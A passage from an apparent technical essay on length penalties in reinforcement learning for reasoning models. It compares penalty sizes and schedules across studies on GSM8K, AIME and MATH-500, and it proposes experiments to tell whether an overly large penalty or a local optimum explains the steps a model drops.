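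At α = 4, answers are much shorter and only slightly less accurate. Only 26 of 1,319 answers on GSM8K still contained a separate block of thinking, compared with all 30 on AIME, so the trained model did distinguish between easy and hard questions.

For a smaller model, the headline results combine runs with two different values of α. Training with α = 2 alone still raised accuracy from 76.5% to 86.2% on GSM8K and from 27.7% to 33.3% on AIME, and it shortened answers on both. The comparison doesn't include the same training without a length term, so the gains may come from reinforcement learning itself.

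The results at α = 10 show a different kind of failure. The penalized score on AIME, calculated from average lengths, fell from roughly 0.60 to 0.47, so the length penalty can't explain the loss there. But the training questions included no competition problems, so the model had no chance to learn a better policy for them. On GSM8K, which it was trained on, the score rose from about 1.16 to 1.64. The model apparently learned to answer easy questions briefly and then did the same with hard ones.

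### Delays and conditions

Kimi k1.5's developers found in preliminary experiments that the length penalty could slow the early phase of training, so they first trained the model without it and then applied a constant penalty. This is the warm-up described earlier, and it could protect complementary steps in the same way. Wang and colleagues mention no delay when they describe their version of the Kimi k1.5 rule, so the poor results of that version may not reflect how the rule performs as the developers used it.

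Wang and colleagues' own schedule runs in the opposite direction. The reward for a right answer is

1 + α × conciseness × (s + d)

where s falls from 1 to 0.37 during training and d rises from 1 to 2.72 with the share of right attempts. The pressure to be concise is therefore strongest at the start. Removing the schedule lowered the validation reward by 3.9%, removing the difficulty term lowered it by 4.9%, and removing both lowered it by 8.3%. A strong early incentive is less risky here because it never applies to wrong answers. These results don't show that it would be safe with a charge on every answer.

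Applying the length penalty only to right answers does not protect accuracy if the penalty is too large. In one test, *ExpThink* (2026) gave a reward of 0 to right answers that were too long, the same as to wrong answers. The model learned to write very short and mostly wrong answers, scoring 7.9% on AIME 2024 and 43.6% on MATH-500. With a reward of 0.5 for right answers that were too long, accuracy was 28.8% and 82.2%. A reward of 0.7 improved accuracy on most tests by another 2 to 7 points but made answers over 50% longer.

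This could be due to a badly set penalty, a local optimum, or both. The harshest rule gave full value to short correct answers and none to long ones. If many of the correct answers from the model trained at 0.5 were short enough, that model would also have scored higher under the harshest rule, which would mean the learner trained under that rule missed a better policy.

Designers can also vary the penalty within an answer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a fixed penalty for every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME, probably because it discouraged the depth that hard problems need. Spreading a total penalty evenly over the steps avoided most of the damage. The paper's method, which penalizes some steps more than others, reached the same average accuracy of 53.4% with 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676. If checks and repairs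 are complementary, this method will protect them only if it counts a check as useful before the repair has happened.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether a model drops steps from its answers because the length penalty is too high or because the model is stuck in a local optimum. They could train two copies on the same questions with the same final penalty, applying it to one copy from the start of training and to the other only after its accuracy had levelled off. Both would train until their penalized scores stopped rising. If the second copy then scored clearly higher on the training questions, the early penalty would have led the first to a local optimum. If both dropped the same steps and scored the same, the size of the penalty would be the likelier explanation, although both could still have missed something better.

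A third copy could test that possibility by starting from a policy known to score well. For Xie and colleagues' penalty of 0.005, this could be the model that writes terse equations. The other two copies would be stuck if they settled near 0.21 while the third stayed near 0.40. Repeating the experiment with a leave-one-out baseline would show how much of the problem comes from GRPO's division.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in simulations where a learner can answer or abstain, and wrong answers carry a penalty. At a penalty of 4.5, learners that treated abstaining as one of their actions stopped answering altogether and got a utility of 0, when up to 0.199 was possible. A different design achieved 94% to 100% of the best possible utility at the same penalty, so the penalty wasn't the cause. At a penalty of 1, both designs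 matched the best policy.

No study described here makes that comparison for length. To test complementarity as well, researchers would need two sets of questions with equally long solutions, one where each extra step improves the answer by itself and one where a check helps only if a repair follows. If the same penalty made the model drop worthwhile steps mainly in the second set, that would be direct evidence that length penalties discourage complementary steps more than independent ones.
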